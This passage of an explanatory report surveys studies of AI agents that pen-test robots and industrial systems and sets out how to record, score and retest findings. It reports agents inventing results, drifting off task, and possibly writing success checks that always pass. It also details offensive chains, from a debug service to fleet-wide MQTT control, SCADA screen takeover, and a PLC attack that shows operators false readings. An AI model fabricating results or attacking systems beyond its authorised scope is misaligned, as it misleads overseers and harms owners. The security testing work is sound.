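In those tasks, the Joanneum system combined its language models with fixed rules. Its executor had scripts that the researchers had written for ROS, and a fixed routine recognised a list of topics in the output. Somma and colleagues credit this combination. Since the two systems differ in several ways, the comparison cannot show how much the graph memory or the third agent contributed. A run with the scripts but without GraphMemory would have helped to separate these effects.

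The system also works in modes. In scanning mode, the agents can only map the network, and in ROS exploitation mode, they look for topics and read data from them. The paper is inconsistent about who changes the mode. In one passage, the software does so when a scan finds the port that a ROS 1 master normally uses, and in another, a person does. Either way, the planning agent doesn't have to work out that it should attack ROS next. Somma and colleagues describe the design as a middle way between manual and fully autonomous testing, which gives a fairer picture of it than the 100% might.

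### Free exploration of three consumer robots

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave their agent, CAI, much more freedom in the consumer robot tests, which they also published in March 2026. In the five-step protocol, CAI received the product's name, looked for network and radio interfaces, tested these for weaknesses under human oversight, and developed working attacks where feasible. The last step was to evaluate what a successful attack could do in the real world.

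| Robot | Findings | Critical or high | Main way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | 8 | An open debugging service, then credentials that all the lawnmowers shared |
| Hypershell X exoskeleton | 12 | 12 | A Bluetooth link without authentication, and a cloud service that revealed owners' data |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | 10 | A Bluetooth link without authentication, with commands learned from the phone app |

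On the lawnmower, CAI used each result to take its next step. It scanned the local network and found a debugging service that gave full control of the robot's computer without a password. It then searched the computer's files and found credentials for the manufacturer's MQTT broker. The broker's management interface still had its factory password, and CAI used the interface to confirm that it could send commands to any lawnmower in the fleet.

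The main attraction of free exploration is that nobody had to write out this chain in advance. The lack of a script is also the main danger, because the chain began on a robot in the laboratory and ended on a server that the robot's owner did not control.

CAI reverse-engineered the window cleaner's phone app, worked out the format of the Bluetooth commands and tried them on the robot. Sixteen commands worked without authentication, including those to move, spray water and restore the factory settings. This test is stronger evidence about physical effects than anything in the Joanneum study, because a real robot received the commands.

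The total of 38 findings depends partly on how they are counted. Two entries for the window cleaner concern data protection rules, and two for the lawnmower describe the same unencrypted MQTT connection. A few others lack a working attack or a second observation. The main weaknesses are serious whatever the total, since one open debugging service is enough to take over a lawnmower.

#### Seven hours against 33

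CAI spent about 7 hours in total assessing the three robots. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that human experts would need 33 hours for the same work, which would make CAI nearly five times as fast. They also estimate that three agents working in parallel would finish in about 3 hours.

The estimate is rough because the times are approximate, were not measured under controlled conditions, and cover validating only most of the weaknesses. Human operators also guided CAI, so the 7 hours do not represent an agent working alone.

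The comparison includes only one actual human test, in which an independent team examined the exoskeleton in about 5 hours with similar results. The 33 hours average 11 per robot. If experts had also needed 5 hours for each of the other two robots, the total would be 15, and CAI would be only about twice as fast. The abstract describes the conventional effort as months of specialised research, which is far more than 33 hours.

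Five of the eight authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, and two more are external collaborators of the firm. This matters mainly for the speed comparison, because people with an interest in CAI's success both guided the agent and estimated how long its competitors would take. It casts little doubt on the weaknesses, which another tester could check on the same robot models.

### Looking up known attacks

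Many robots contain ordinary network software with known flaws, and an agent can test these without inventing new attacks. *VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of two agents built for this purpose. The system targeted Internet of Things (IoT) devices, meaning everyday equipment with a network connection, rather than robots.

The first agent scans the target and looks up each service and its version in a public database of exploits. It then plans the order of attacks so that an attack that needs a password comes after one that can obtain it. The second agent chooses a script for each attack, writes the command and runs it. The first agent judges the outcome from the output and either moves on or asks the second agent to try a different approach. Both agents ran on ChatGPT 5.1.

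Swinea and colleagues tested ten attacks on IoTGoat, a deliberately vulnerable router, and three on Metasploitable2, an older practice machine. Both ran as virtual machines. Each attack had 20 runs:

| Target | Attack executions | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoTGoat | 200 | 189 (94.5%) | 5 refusals by the model, 5 faulty commands, 1 invented result |
| Metasploitable2 | 60 | 58 (96.7%) | 2 refusals by the model |
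| Total | 260 | 247 (95.0%) | 13 |

Seven of the ten IoTGoat attacks succeeded every time according to the text, but only six did according to the results table. The two least successful attacks, which opened a hidden access route and crashed a name server, each succeeded in 16 of 20 runs.

The high overall rate shows that the agents can repeatedly write a working command for a known flaw, but not that they would find flaws in an unfamiliar device. The targets were public exercises, and the model had probably learned about one of them, IoTGoat, from its training data. In one printed output, the model names IoTGoat when it chooses a script, although the prompt printed for that attack does not mention it.

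The system took 8 minutes and 31 seconds on average to run all ten attacks one after another, and 3 minutes and 50 seconds when it ran independent attacks in parallel. A robot tester can run read-only checks in parallel too, but parallel attacks on the same cart would give ambiguous results, because the wheel sensors cannot show which of two commands made it move.

Several of the attacks, including default passwords, tampered updates and exposed data, match rows of the coverage matrix, so a lookup of this kind is a sensible early step in a robot test. However, it would probably miss the warehouse's unprotected motor controller, because public databases don't list a mistake that one company made in its own set-up.

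### Reaching a robot arm

In October 2026, the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton reported trials in which AI models moved a robot arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes the test bed, in an isolated laboratory in Virginia, as a stand-in for a factory. The test bed had hundreds of devices in separate network zones, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and the arm. A SCADA system, the software operators use to watch and control a plant, connected them.

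The models achieved all eight objectives the firm set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes another test, in which an agent found the arm's programming interface and obtained administrator rights. It mapped the arm's protection zones and movement limits before making a controlled movement. The test took a few minutes. A careful human tester would also map the limits first, but the same map would help an attacker cause harm.

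The SCADA test shows how a model can use a failed attempt. The model first changed the wrong version of the operators' screen and detected no effect on the displays. It then listed the live sessions, found editable code in the exported project, and rebuilt its attack. The new attack took over the control room screen.

The same model found that one gateway had logged-in connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. It concluded that an attacker could send real commands to the PLCs while showing the operators false readings. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, notes that the model inferred this and did not deceive an operator with false readings. A tester should still allow for this possibility, because a success check that reads the arm's position through such a gateway could also be wrong.

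Firewalls and the separation of network zones slowed the models or blocked some actions. One controller at first refused a stop command, and in one run a motor's local control setting prevented a model from starting it remotely. But the models often found another route. Help Net Security notes that they mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so the trials are better evidence of how fast a model can exploit missing authentication than of its ability to break strong protection.

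The evidence is also hard to generalise. Booz Allen chose the objectives and equipment, and did not name the two models. Eurasia Review calls for independent replication. Help Net Security does not report the number of attempts per objective, so "eight out of eight" is not a success rate. But the arm did move, so this is the clearest case among the four studies of an agent reaching industrial machinery from a network.

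### Where a human still decides

| Study | Decisions that people made |
|---|---|
| Joanneum | The range of addresses and, according to one passage, when to switch from scanning to attacking |
| CAI on consumer robots | How to guide the tests, and when to step in as an attack extended into a manufacturer's cloud |
| VEXAIoT | The target and, if they wished, the goals; people could watch and intervene, but the system did not need them |
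| Booz Allen | Whether to allow each exploit and each action with a physical effect |

These decisions differ in how much they help the agent. Booz Allen's approvals could stop a movement without telling a model what to try. The operators gave the models the boundaries of the subnetworks. InfoCom reports that they also gave some general directions, but Help Net Security writes that they gave nothing else.

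In another experiment, the human contributed part of the solution. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* describes how the security company Forescout used Claude Code to adapt an attack from one PLC to another model from the same manufacturer. Claude could run analysis tools and connect to the PLC. In its first session, it misread the program and produced an attack that did not work, and in later sessions it pursued false leads in unrelated code.

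The researchers switched to a model that could take in more text and told it to ask for help if it was unsure about the firmware. They also pointed it to the place where the program copied the attacker's input into memory. The work took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model fees. Once the attack worked, the AI wrote several versions of it within minutes, each with a different effect on the PLC.

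Forescout's result is useful to an owner who has an expert, but it is weak evidence of what an agent can do alone. The test log should therefore distinguish approvals from hints. If a technician tells the agent that Cart 2 has an unprotected motor controller, the agent's attack can still confirm the weakness, but the owner learns little about whether the agent would have found it without the hint.

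An agent can propose its next action within seconds, but the person approving it has to work out whether the arm will hit something. If the person approves quickly to keep up, the approval loses much of its value. On a live robot, the tester should let the agent wait, even though the test will then take longer than the headline times.

A person also has to decide when to end the test. An agent that has found nothing on the Bluetooth link for an hour may be close to a discovery or may be repeating itself. The agent's own report is a poor guide here, but the command log shows whether the last 20 attempts differed.

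### One agent or several, fixed or free

The four studies do not show whether several agents work better than one. HackSynth also divides the work between two agents, so the Joanneum comparison is between two multi-agent systems, and the other studies used different targets. Separate roles have a practical advantage for robots because the tester can give each role different permissions. The planning agent needs no connection to the carts, and only the executor's commands need approval.

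The software around a model can matter as much as the model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes an earlier test in which Booz Allen let 18 models attack a corporate network unaided. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. Booz Allen then gave the 15th-placed model an attack harness, which is software that organises a model's work and gives it tools, and that model matched Mythos. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that evaluating models in isolation understates the risk. The record of a robot test should therefore name the harness and its version as well as the model, because a change in either could explain why a second test finds more.

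Fixed routines tend to fail when the target differs from what their designer expected. If the Joanneum system starts its ROS attack only when it detects the usual port of a ROS 1 master, it will never attack a robot that runs only ROS 2 unless a person changes the mode. The routine then reports nothing unusual, which the tester may mistake for evidence that the robot is secure. VEXAIoT similarly misses flaws outside its database.

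Agents with more freedom fail in more varied ways. Somma and colleagues sorted the failures they saw with an existing taxonomy, which other researchers had built from 150 recorded runs of multi-agent systems:

- In task derailment, the agent leaves its assignment. With Gemma in the planning role, the Joanneum system started vulnerability scans that nobody had asked for and did not find the ROS master.
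- In step repetition, the agent keeps trying much the same thing. HackSynth repeated similar scans after they had failed.
- In a mismatch between reasoning and action, the agent's command does not do what its plan requires. HackSynth often scanned only the most common ports when it needed to scan all of them, and therefore missed the services it was looking for.

The last failure causes the most trouble for a coverage matrix. If the agent wrongly concludes it has scanned every port, it will report the whole interface as tested. The tester should fill in the matrix from the commands that actually ran, which ordinary code can extract from the log.

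More capable models seem to need fewer fixed routines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute test on a well-protected simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models received only the objective, then formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

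This network contained no robots and no staff to respond to the attack, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. The Joanneum study used much weaker models, so its results probably understate what a current agent could do without prepared scripts.

When a strong model explored freely, the median run still took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. A run that long costs a few hundred dollars at most on a simulated network, but on a live robot someone has to stand beside the stop button throughout, which takes about two working days even for a 15-hour run.

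It therefore makes sense for the agent to begin with fixed routines that cover each row of the matrix in the same way on every robot, so that tests can be compared. The agent can then explore freely, mostly on simulated or containerised copies, and can find problems the routines don't cover. A discovery such as the lawnmower's shared credentials can become a new routine for the next robot.

None of the four studies attacked a robot planner, so they provide no direct evidence about the coverage matrix's attacks on language models. The loop should work on planners too. Chepuri and Srivastava used a small version of it, in which a second model revised its text after each reply from the planner. But a planner may answer the same text differently each time, so the agent has to repeat an attempt before it can tell whether a change in wording changed the result.

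A testing agent may also refuse to attack. Refusals caused 7 of VEXAIoT's 13 failures, although Swinea and colleagues had worded their prompts to reduce them. Booz Allen (2026) found by late October that every leading American provider it had tested restricts autonomous attacks through refusals, screening or special authorisation. A tester with a legitimate contract may need to apply for authorisation before the test. If the agent still refuses, another agent or a person has to try the attack.

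## Recording a finding so that others can repeat it

When an attack works, the tester's log contains a few decisive commands among hundreds that led nowhere. The engineer who has to repair the fault needs a shorter, more exact account, so the tester writes up a finding, which is a record of the weakness and its conditions, evidence, effect and severity.

A brief description is rarely enough to repeat a finding on a robot. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) criticises a public CVE entry for a flaw in ROS software. The entry contained a description and a few pointers to the code, but no details of the tested system, no working attack and no basis for a severity score. A manufacturer could hardly tell from this whether the flaw affected its own robots. The RVD has fields for the system, the steps that reproduce the flaw,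 a container image in which to reproduce it, and any repair. The table below builds on these fields and adds what a test by an AI agent needs.

| Field | What the tester writes down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Firmware, middleware, robot planner and command gate, with any changed settings | The attack may work on one cart and fail on another with a different setting |
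| Starting state | Position, battery charge, active missions, the planner's conversation history | An earlier step may have made the attack possible |
| Access assumed | Where the attacker is and what they already hold, such as a password | This determines who could carry out the attack |
| Attack script | The program that repeats the attack | An engineer can run it without the testing agent |
| Success check | The exact condition and the sensor or log it uses | Two people running the script will reach the same verdict |
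| Raw evidence | Network recordings, logs, sensor readings and video | A reader can look for another explanation |
| Physical effect | What moved, how far and how fast | The severity score may leave this out |
| Severity | The score and the values behind it | The owner can recalculate it for a different building |
| Attack class | The row and column of the coverage matrix | The owner can see which security property failed |
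| Suspected cause | The likeliest fault, labelled as a suspicion | An engineer who trusts a wrong guess may repair the wrong part |
| Attempts and successes | Every valid attempt, including failures, for each test bed | One success in 50 attempts calls for a different response from 50 in 50 |

The last field takes more work than testers may expect. By the same calculation as for the 40 failed Bluetooth attempts, an attack that succeeds three times out of three could still have a true success rate as low as 37%. After ten successes out of ten, the lower limit is 74%. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) proposes at least three runs per target, while *PentestChain* (Patel and Almaiah, 2026) specifies at least ten trials per configuration. Three runs can show that a success was not a fluke, but they give little information about how often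 an attack on a robot planner will work.

### Making the attack script repeatable

An attack script repeats the attack behind a finding from a stated starting condition. It should contain only the steps that worked, and it should not call the testing agent, which might take a different route the second time. A typical script has six steps:

1. Restore the software, maps and missions, and put the robot in its starting position.
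2. Confirm that the robot obeys an authorised command.
3. Carry out the attack.
4. Wait for the effect, up to a fixed time limit.
5. Run the success check and save the evidence.
6. Return the robot to its safe state.

If the robot ignores the authorised command in step 2, the run is invalid and does not count as a failed attack. The time limit in step 4 helps prevent unrelated movement from being counted as a successful attack. For example, if a cart drives to its charger two minutes after the attack, the attack probably did not cause the movement.

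In a simulator, the script loads a saved state and sets the seed, the number from which the program generates its random values. The same seed gives the same sensor noise and obstacles, but not always the same result, because messages between programs can arrive in a different order. The tester should use one seed to reproduce the finding and several others to see whether the attack depended on luck.

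A robot planner's output is hard to reproduce. The tester records the model's exact version, the full prompt and the settings that control how randomly it chooses words. Even these do not guarantee the same answer, and a cloud provider may later withdraw that version. It also helps to save the harmful plan and write two scripts. One sends the misleading text to the planner and counts how often the plan changes. The other passes the saved plan straight to the command gate, so an engineer can work on the gate without running the planner.

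A container image saves the next person from rebuilding the software, so Mayoral Vilches and colleagues gave it a separate field. For physical tests, the record must also include the robot's serial number and hardware revision.

Where the real attack would be dangerous, the script uses a harmless substitute, such as turning a cart's wheels slowly on a stand instead of driving it at full speed. The substitute limits what the finding can show. In the consumer robot tests, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues sent harmless test data to the window cleaner's update service, which accepted it without checking a signature. This was a sensible precaution on a real robot, but it shows only that a stranger can write to the update service, not that the robot would start up with a stranger's firmware.

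The success check has to be independent of the testing agent, so the agent should not write it. An agent that writes its own check may produce one that passes whatever happens. A person should therefore try the check on a robot that stands still and on one that moves, and confirm that the two results differ.

### Grades of evidence

Two findings can have the same severity score even when one is based on a hundred successful attacks and the other on a suspicious line of code. Grading the evidence separately shows this difference. The consumer robot study contains examples of most grades because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues state which findings they could not confirm.

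| Grade | Requirement | Example from the consumer robots |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected from code | The code or a default setting suggests a weakness, but nobody has made an attack work | Two exoskeleton findings |
| Seen once | The attack worked, but nobody has repeated it | Another company's data in the window cleaner's cloud |
| Repeated | The attack works again from the same starting state | The window cleaner accepts the same Bluetooth command several times |
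| Repeated with physical effect | A sensor or observer confirms the same movement each time | Movement and spray commands on the window cleaner come closest |

Both exoskeleton findings came from the phone app's code. In one, a conversion turns negative values (−128 to −1) into positive ones (128 to 255), which might reverse a motor setting. In the other, the app reserves memory based on the length stated in an incoming Bluetooth message, so a false length might exhaust it. The researchers had no working attack for either but scored their severity at 8.0 and 8.2, both "high". The next step for the first would be to send a negative value to an unoccupied exoskeleton on a stand and measure what the motor does.

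In the cloud finding, CAI used the window cleaner's credentials and received the list of controls for another company's air conditioner. Later attempts to repeat this failed, perhaps because the first result had depended on the cloud's load or on stored data. The researchers were still right to report it, since a leak between customers would be serious and the cloud's operator has logs that could show what happened.

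The study's labels fail to flag some weak evidence. The researchers inferred from the chip's default settings that the window cleaner's debugging port was unlocked, without checking. They also scored a set of exoskeleton database passwords at 9.9 without trying them on the live databases. Leaving those databases alone was probably right, but the evidence shows only that the passwords were exposed, not that they still work. Even for the window cleaner's movements, the study reports neither the number of attempts nor sensor measurements, so another tester would have to supply both before assigning the highest grade.

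In 2019, Mayoral Vilches and colleagues defined a vulnerability for RVD as a flaw that someone can exploit, and a bug as a flaw that nobody has confirmed to be exploitable. The two exoskeleton findings would therefore be bugs, but the 2026 study, by the same lead researcher, counts them among its 38 vulnerabilities.

The owner may need to act right away even on a finding with a low grade. If a motor on an exoskeleton might reverse, for example, people should probably stop wearing it until someone has run the test.

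### Evidence that does not rest on the agent's word

A testing agent can report a success that never happened, as in the Automation-Exploit tests. dos Santos argues that the harness should prevent this. The paper sets out five properties, each with a test that a harness can pass or fail:

- Evidence grounding means that ordinary code has checked the raw output behind every claim. Agreement between several language models does not count. The test is to plant a plausible but invented piece of output, which must not lead to a confirmed finding.
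- Under non-destructive claim reduction, the harness cuts an exaggerated finding down to what the evidence supports. If the agent has measured that a login page allows unlimited attempts, this stays in the report even if nobody has guessed a password.
- Computed severity comes from a fixed calculation. Two weaknesses of the same type must receive different scores if the agent demonstrated different effects.
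- Enforced authorisation is a signed permission that lists the permitted targets. The agent can narrow it during the test but never widen it.
- A tamper-evident log reveals later changes. Each entry rᵢ gets a fingerprint hᵢ = H(rᵢ ∥ hᵢ₋₁), which depends on the entry and on the previous fingerprint, so altering one entry breaks the chain after it. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every fingerprint, so the harness also has to deposit some of them with an outside party.

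The paper's example is NeuroSploit, an open-source harness that dos Santos developed and declares as a competing interest. In an archived run against a public practice website, NeuroSploit scheduled 245 agents, 25 of which produced a verified finding. After 3.55 hours it had 27 findings, 32 attack scripts and 27 screenshots. Each finding's record includes the evidence, a reference to its script, the reviewing models' votes and a severity label.

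The CVSS score field is empty in all 27 findings, and the run left no authorisation token or audit log. Nobody saved the model's version, randomness setting or seed, so another tester could rerun the scripts but could not repeat the run that produced them. Dos Santos also did not compare the findings with a full list of the website's flaws, so the run does not show how many findings were correct or how many flaws the agents missed.

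NeuroSploit has 27 validators (the number is unrelated to the 27 findings), each a piece of ordinary code that checks the evidence for one type of weakness. For SQL injection, in which an attacker's text changes a database query, the validator requires a repeatable difference between the reply to a normal request and the reply to an attack. Dos Santos tried the harness on a related practice website known to contain this weakness. The harness again scheduled 245 agents but confirmed nothing, because the runs ended before any agent had produced the required difference.

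A strict validator keeps false findings out of a report, but it can also keep out real ones. The harness labels a weakness "needs review" when no validator exists for its type. A robot tester should do the same with any weakness suspected from reading code, and put it in a separate list that the owner can still see. None of the listed validators covers movement, so for a robot the success check has to cover it.

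Separate tests of the signed permission mostly succeeded. NeuroSploit rejected permissions with altered text or the wrong signature and recognised an expired one. But when the main target of a test lay outside a valid permission, the harness scanned it anyway and logged the start as allowed. Dos Santos reports this gap and rates the property as only partly met. The gap is the most important one for a tester who has one customer's permission while another customer's robot is next door.

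### Severity when a robot can hurt someone

CVSS was designed for computers that hold information. In version 3, the basic score for a flaw whose effects stay within one component is

score = 6.42·K + 8.22·V·X·P·U, with K = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A),

rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four factors are larger the easier the attack is: V for distance, X for complexity, P for the privileges an attacker needs, and U for whether a user has to help. If K is 0, so is the score.

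The Common Vulnerability Scoring System has no term for injury, so altering a robot's error messages and swinging its arm at somebody could both count as a complete loss of integrity. Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*. RVSS adds 1.2·H to K, where H is 0.15 for possible harm to the surroundings and 0.35 for possible harm to people. It distinguishes a robot in a public place from one behind a fence, and multiplies the ease of attack by a factor that grows with the age of the flaw.

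| Weakness | CVSS 3.0 | RVSS | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Robotis robots accept movement commands without a login | 9.1 | 7.7 | The attacker usually needs a nearby network and physical access |
| A VGo telepresence robot runs an attacker's commands | 8.8 | 10 | Possible harm to the surroundings, and age |
| An attacker can take over Universal Robots arms | 10 | 10 | Both scores are at the maximum |
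| ROS 2 middleware hangs when a program ends | 0 | 5.9 | Assumed harm to people in the worst case |

The comparison is better evidence for including a safety term than for these particular weights. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues describe the telepresence robot as slow and not very dangerous, yet it scores the same as an industrial arm that could seriously injure somebody. The middleware's score of 5.9 depends on a guess that an attacker could use a hanging program to take control of a robot. The age factor raises a flaw's score each year that the manufacturer ignores it, so the score partly reflects a judgement about the manufacturer. For a flaw between one and three years old, the paper gives this factor as 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 in different places, which would put the Robotis score between 7.6 and 7.9.

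Version 4.0 of CVSS has since added safety metrics. SecurityWeek quotes FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, as calling them a key enhancement for industrial and connected devices. The metrics come in two forms. One is a supplemental label, which does not change the score, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. The label is also coarse, because its value "present" covers every consequence from "marginal" to "catastrophic", according to *Safety* by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities.

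The other form, one of the environmental values that the owner adjusts for a particular site, does affect the score. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* reserves it for cases where an attack could predictably injure someone. An owner who reads only the manufacturer's basic score will miss it. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* provides a finer scale that also accounts for whether an operator could keep the system safe by ordinary means, which for a robot might be the stop button.

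A score also mixes what the tester saw with what might happen. dos Santos separates the two into a demonstrated score and a potential score. The demonstrated score is at most 6.9 if the agent only reached the weak point, 8.9 if it read data, 9.4 if it changed data, and 10 if it ran its own code or crossed into another system. The potential score records the worst case, so a flaw does not look harmless just because the tester sensibly stopped early. The paper's formula calculates both scores from the same evidence, but its worked example uses an assumed worst case for the potential score. The example's method is better, provided the record labels the worst case as assumed. The scale has no step for physical movement, so anyone testing a robot has to add one.

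A finding's score field should stay empty until someone has calculated the score. When Mayoral Vilches and colleagues compared manufacturers, they counted unscored entries as the maximum, as is common in security. This made small manufacturers look worse because fewer researchers had assessed their robots, so the team drew a second chart that counted those entries as the minimum.

### Telling the manufacturer and the public

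In a commissioned test, the owner normally decides who sees the findings, and it is best to settle this in the rules of engagement. But a flaw in the manufacturer's software also affects other customers, who do not know that the test took place.

RVD's policy gives a manufacturer 90 days from first contact before publication, following the example of Google's Project Zero. The forum thread *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* suggests first listing the flaw publicly as a weakness and sending the details privately to the manufacturer. The researcher then publishes the complete attack after 90 days or once a repair is available.

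This works less well if the manufacturer does not want vulnerability reports. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues contacted all three makers of the consumer robots before publishing. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". The researchers say they are withholding specific details of the attacks until patches exist, but their paper includes a default administrator login, the server's name and the format of the window cleaner's commands. Owners need to know which models have a flaw and how to protect themselves, but they don't need the login.

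The researchers had good reasons for not requesting CVE numbers. According to 2024 figures they cite, the US National Vulnerability Database left 93.4% of new entries unanalysed for months, and in April 2025 the CVE programme nearly lost its funding. A robot flaw may also need separate repairs to a radio link, an app and a cloud service, which the CVE system was not designed to coordinate. They regard a CVE number mainly as a credential for the researcher who found the flaw.

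A CVE number is useful even when nobody has analysed the entry. Owners, manufacturers and scanners can use it to confirm that they mean the same flaw. Without these numbers, it would be much harder to compile the account of which Unitree weaknesses have fixes. An agent that looks up known flaws, as VEXAIoT does, may find nothing for a robot whose flaws appear only in a research paper. The RVD paper encourages researchers to apply for CVE numbers, and Alias Robotics used to assign them itself. A record in GCVE (2020), a European vulnerability database, names the company as the assigner for a flaw that let strangers copy indoor maps from a MiR robot. Six years later, anyone can still find that record and another in GCVE about a default password that an attacker could use to switch off safety features.

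RVD could replace CVE for robots, but it had only 110 entries in 2019, and as of May 2024 the newest entry in Alias Robotics' *Issues* dated from February 2023. The researchers are right that assigning a CVE number doesn't fix the vulnerability. But they could have requested numbers without the manufacturers' help, so not having them mostly makes life harder for owners.

### The record for a borrowed token

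In the invented warehouse, the agent discovers that Cart 1 will move on a mission token issued to Cart 2. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack class and interface | Reuse of authority, ROS 2 network |
| Version and configuration | Command gate 2.3, cart firmware 4.1; SROS2 on, so the motor controllers accept movement commands only from the gate |
| Starting state | Cart 1 on a stand, without a mission, inside the area that Cart 2's token covers; token issued less than two minutes ago |
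| Access assumed | Control of a program that may send commands to the gate, and a copy of Cart 2's token |
| Attack script | Sends Cart 1 a command to drive at 0.1 metres per second for one second, with Cart 2's token and the name "Cart 2" in the command |
| Success check | Cart 1's wheels turn by at least 5 centimetres within two seconds, and the gate's log shows that it allowed a command with this token |
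| Control runs | Cart 1 moves with its own token and stays still without one |
| Attempts and successes | Containers: 30 of 30, with five new tokens for each of the six pairings of carts. Real carts: 10 of 10, plus one invalid run with a flat battery |
| Raw evidence | Network recording, gate log, wheel readings and video of every run |
| Physical effect | Shown: the wheels turn by about 10 centimetres. Not shown: driving on the floor or a collision |
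| Grade of evidence | Repeated with physical effect |
| Severity | CVSS 3.1: 5.7. RVSS, assuming that a cart could injure someone: 8.4 |
| Suspected cause | The gate compares the token with the name in the command, not with the cart that receives the command |

The SROS2 setting matters because the warehouse's motor controllers originally accepted commands from any program on the network. If that weakness had still been open, Cart 1 might have moved even if the gate had not accepted the token. The containers had no physical cart to observe, so the check there used the gate's log and the message that reached Cart 1's software.

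The tester calculated the CVSS score by assuming a complete loss of integrity (0.56) and no other loss, an attacker on a nearby network (0.62), low attack complexity (0.77), some existing privileges (0.62) and no help from a user (0.85). This gives 6.42 × 0.56 + 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 5.66, which rounds up to 5.7, or "medium". Accounting for possible injury adds 1.2 × 0.35 = 0.42 to the 0.56 and raises the score to 8.4, or "high". An owner whose carts work behind a fence could reasonably use the lower score.

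The suspected cause needs a separate test. In ten more runs, the script sends the same token to Cart 1 but puts the name "Cart 1" in the command, and the gate rejects the command every time. So the gate compares names, and the fault is probably that it relies on the name the sender supplies. If it had accepted these commands too, the engineer would have had to look for a missing check instead of a misplaced one. If the gate's software came from the manufacturer, other warehouses probably have the same fault, and the owner should pass on the record and the script.

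## Checking that a fix works

After receiving the record of the borrowed token, the engineer changes the command gate, and Cart 1 no longer moves when the script sends it Cart 2's token. This suggests that the fix works, but the cart would also stand still if the update had crashed the gate or changed the cart's network address. Even if the gate did refuse the command, it might still accept the same token for the arm.

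Repairs go wrong often enough to justify more than one test. The survey *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites an estimate that about 12% of security patches are defective, with about 7% not fully fixing the vulnerability and 5% introducing a new one.

### The order of the tests

1. Run the attack script on the old version and confirm that it still succeeds.
2. Apply the fix and change nothing else.
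3. Run the script again and confirm that it fails for the intended reason.
4. Run variant tests, which are changed forms of the original attack. They show whether the fix removed the cause or only blocked one example.
5. Run legitimate tasks and measure the benign completion rate, the share of them that the system still completes.
6. Test the stop function.
7. Keep all of these tests and rerun them after every change. An attack script kept for this purpose, together with its success check, is a regression test.

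Step 1 is still necessary even though the attack has already worked, because months may pass between the finding and the repair, and the script may depend on a map or password that no longer exists. If the script fails on the old version too, its failure on the new one doesn't show that the fix works.

In step 3, the gate's log should give the reason for the refusal. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) also requires the attack to work again once the tester removes the patch, which makes it much less likely that something else stopped the attack. An AI system wrote patches for 23 findings, and all passed this test. However, the researchers relied on the agent's own transcript of the results and did not rerun the tests, and only 11 of the findings came from an independent project's code. A robot that refuses old firmware may also prevent the tester from removing the patch, so the tester should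 run this test in a container or on a spare board.

### Why the original attack is not enough

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a tester can miss by replaying only the original attack. They had 11 AI agents repair 213 flaws in programs written in C and C++. The three best agents' patches stopped the original attack in over 97% of tasks. When the researchers tried other inputs that triggered the same flaws, the share fell to between 75% and 82%. It fell to about half when they also required the program to behave correctly on harmless inputs. The researchers chose flaws whose cause lies away from the place where the program crashes, so patches for simpler flaws would probably do better.

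One example comes from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler sometimes failed to pack a long list of values into an array, and a later routine crashed when it tried to read the array. An agent added a check to that routine. The reported crash disappeared, but similar routines still had the problem, and the compiler still passed on the wrong values. An engineer could make the same mistake in the warehouse by adding a rule that Cart 1 must refuse commands labelled "Cart 2". This would stop the original script but leave the arm unprotected.

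Variant tests should change whatever the fix might depend on, such as the robot, the sender, the order of messages, the timing or the wording. But *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that a patch can pass every such test and still leave attackers another route to the flaw. Someone should also read the change and explain why it removes the cause. This is slow but usually more reliable than testing.

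To check that legitimate tasks still work, *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) compares the old and repaired programs on harmless inputs that run through the changed code, where the two should behave alike. The warehouse's owner could take a month of genuine commands from the gate's log and replay them to the old and new gates in containers, with the clocks set back so that the tokens are still valid. If the new gate refuses a command that the old one allowed, either the old gate was wrong to allow it or the fix has broken something.

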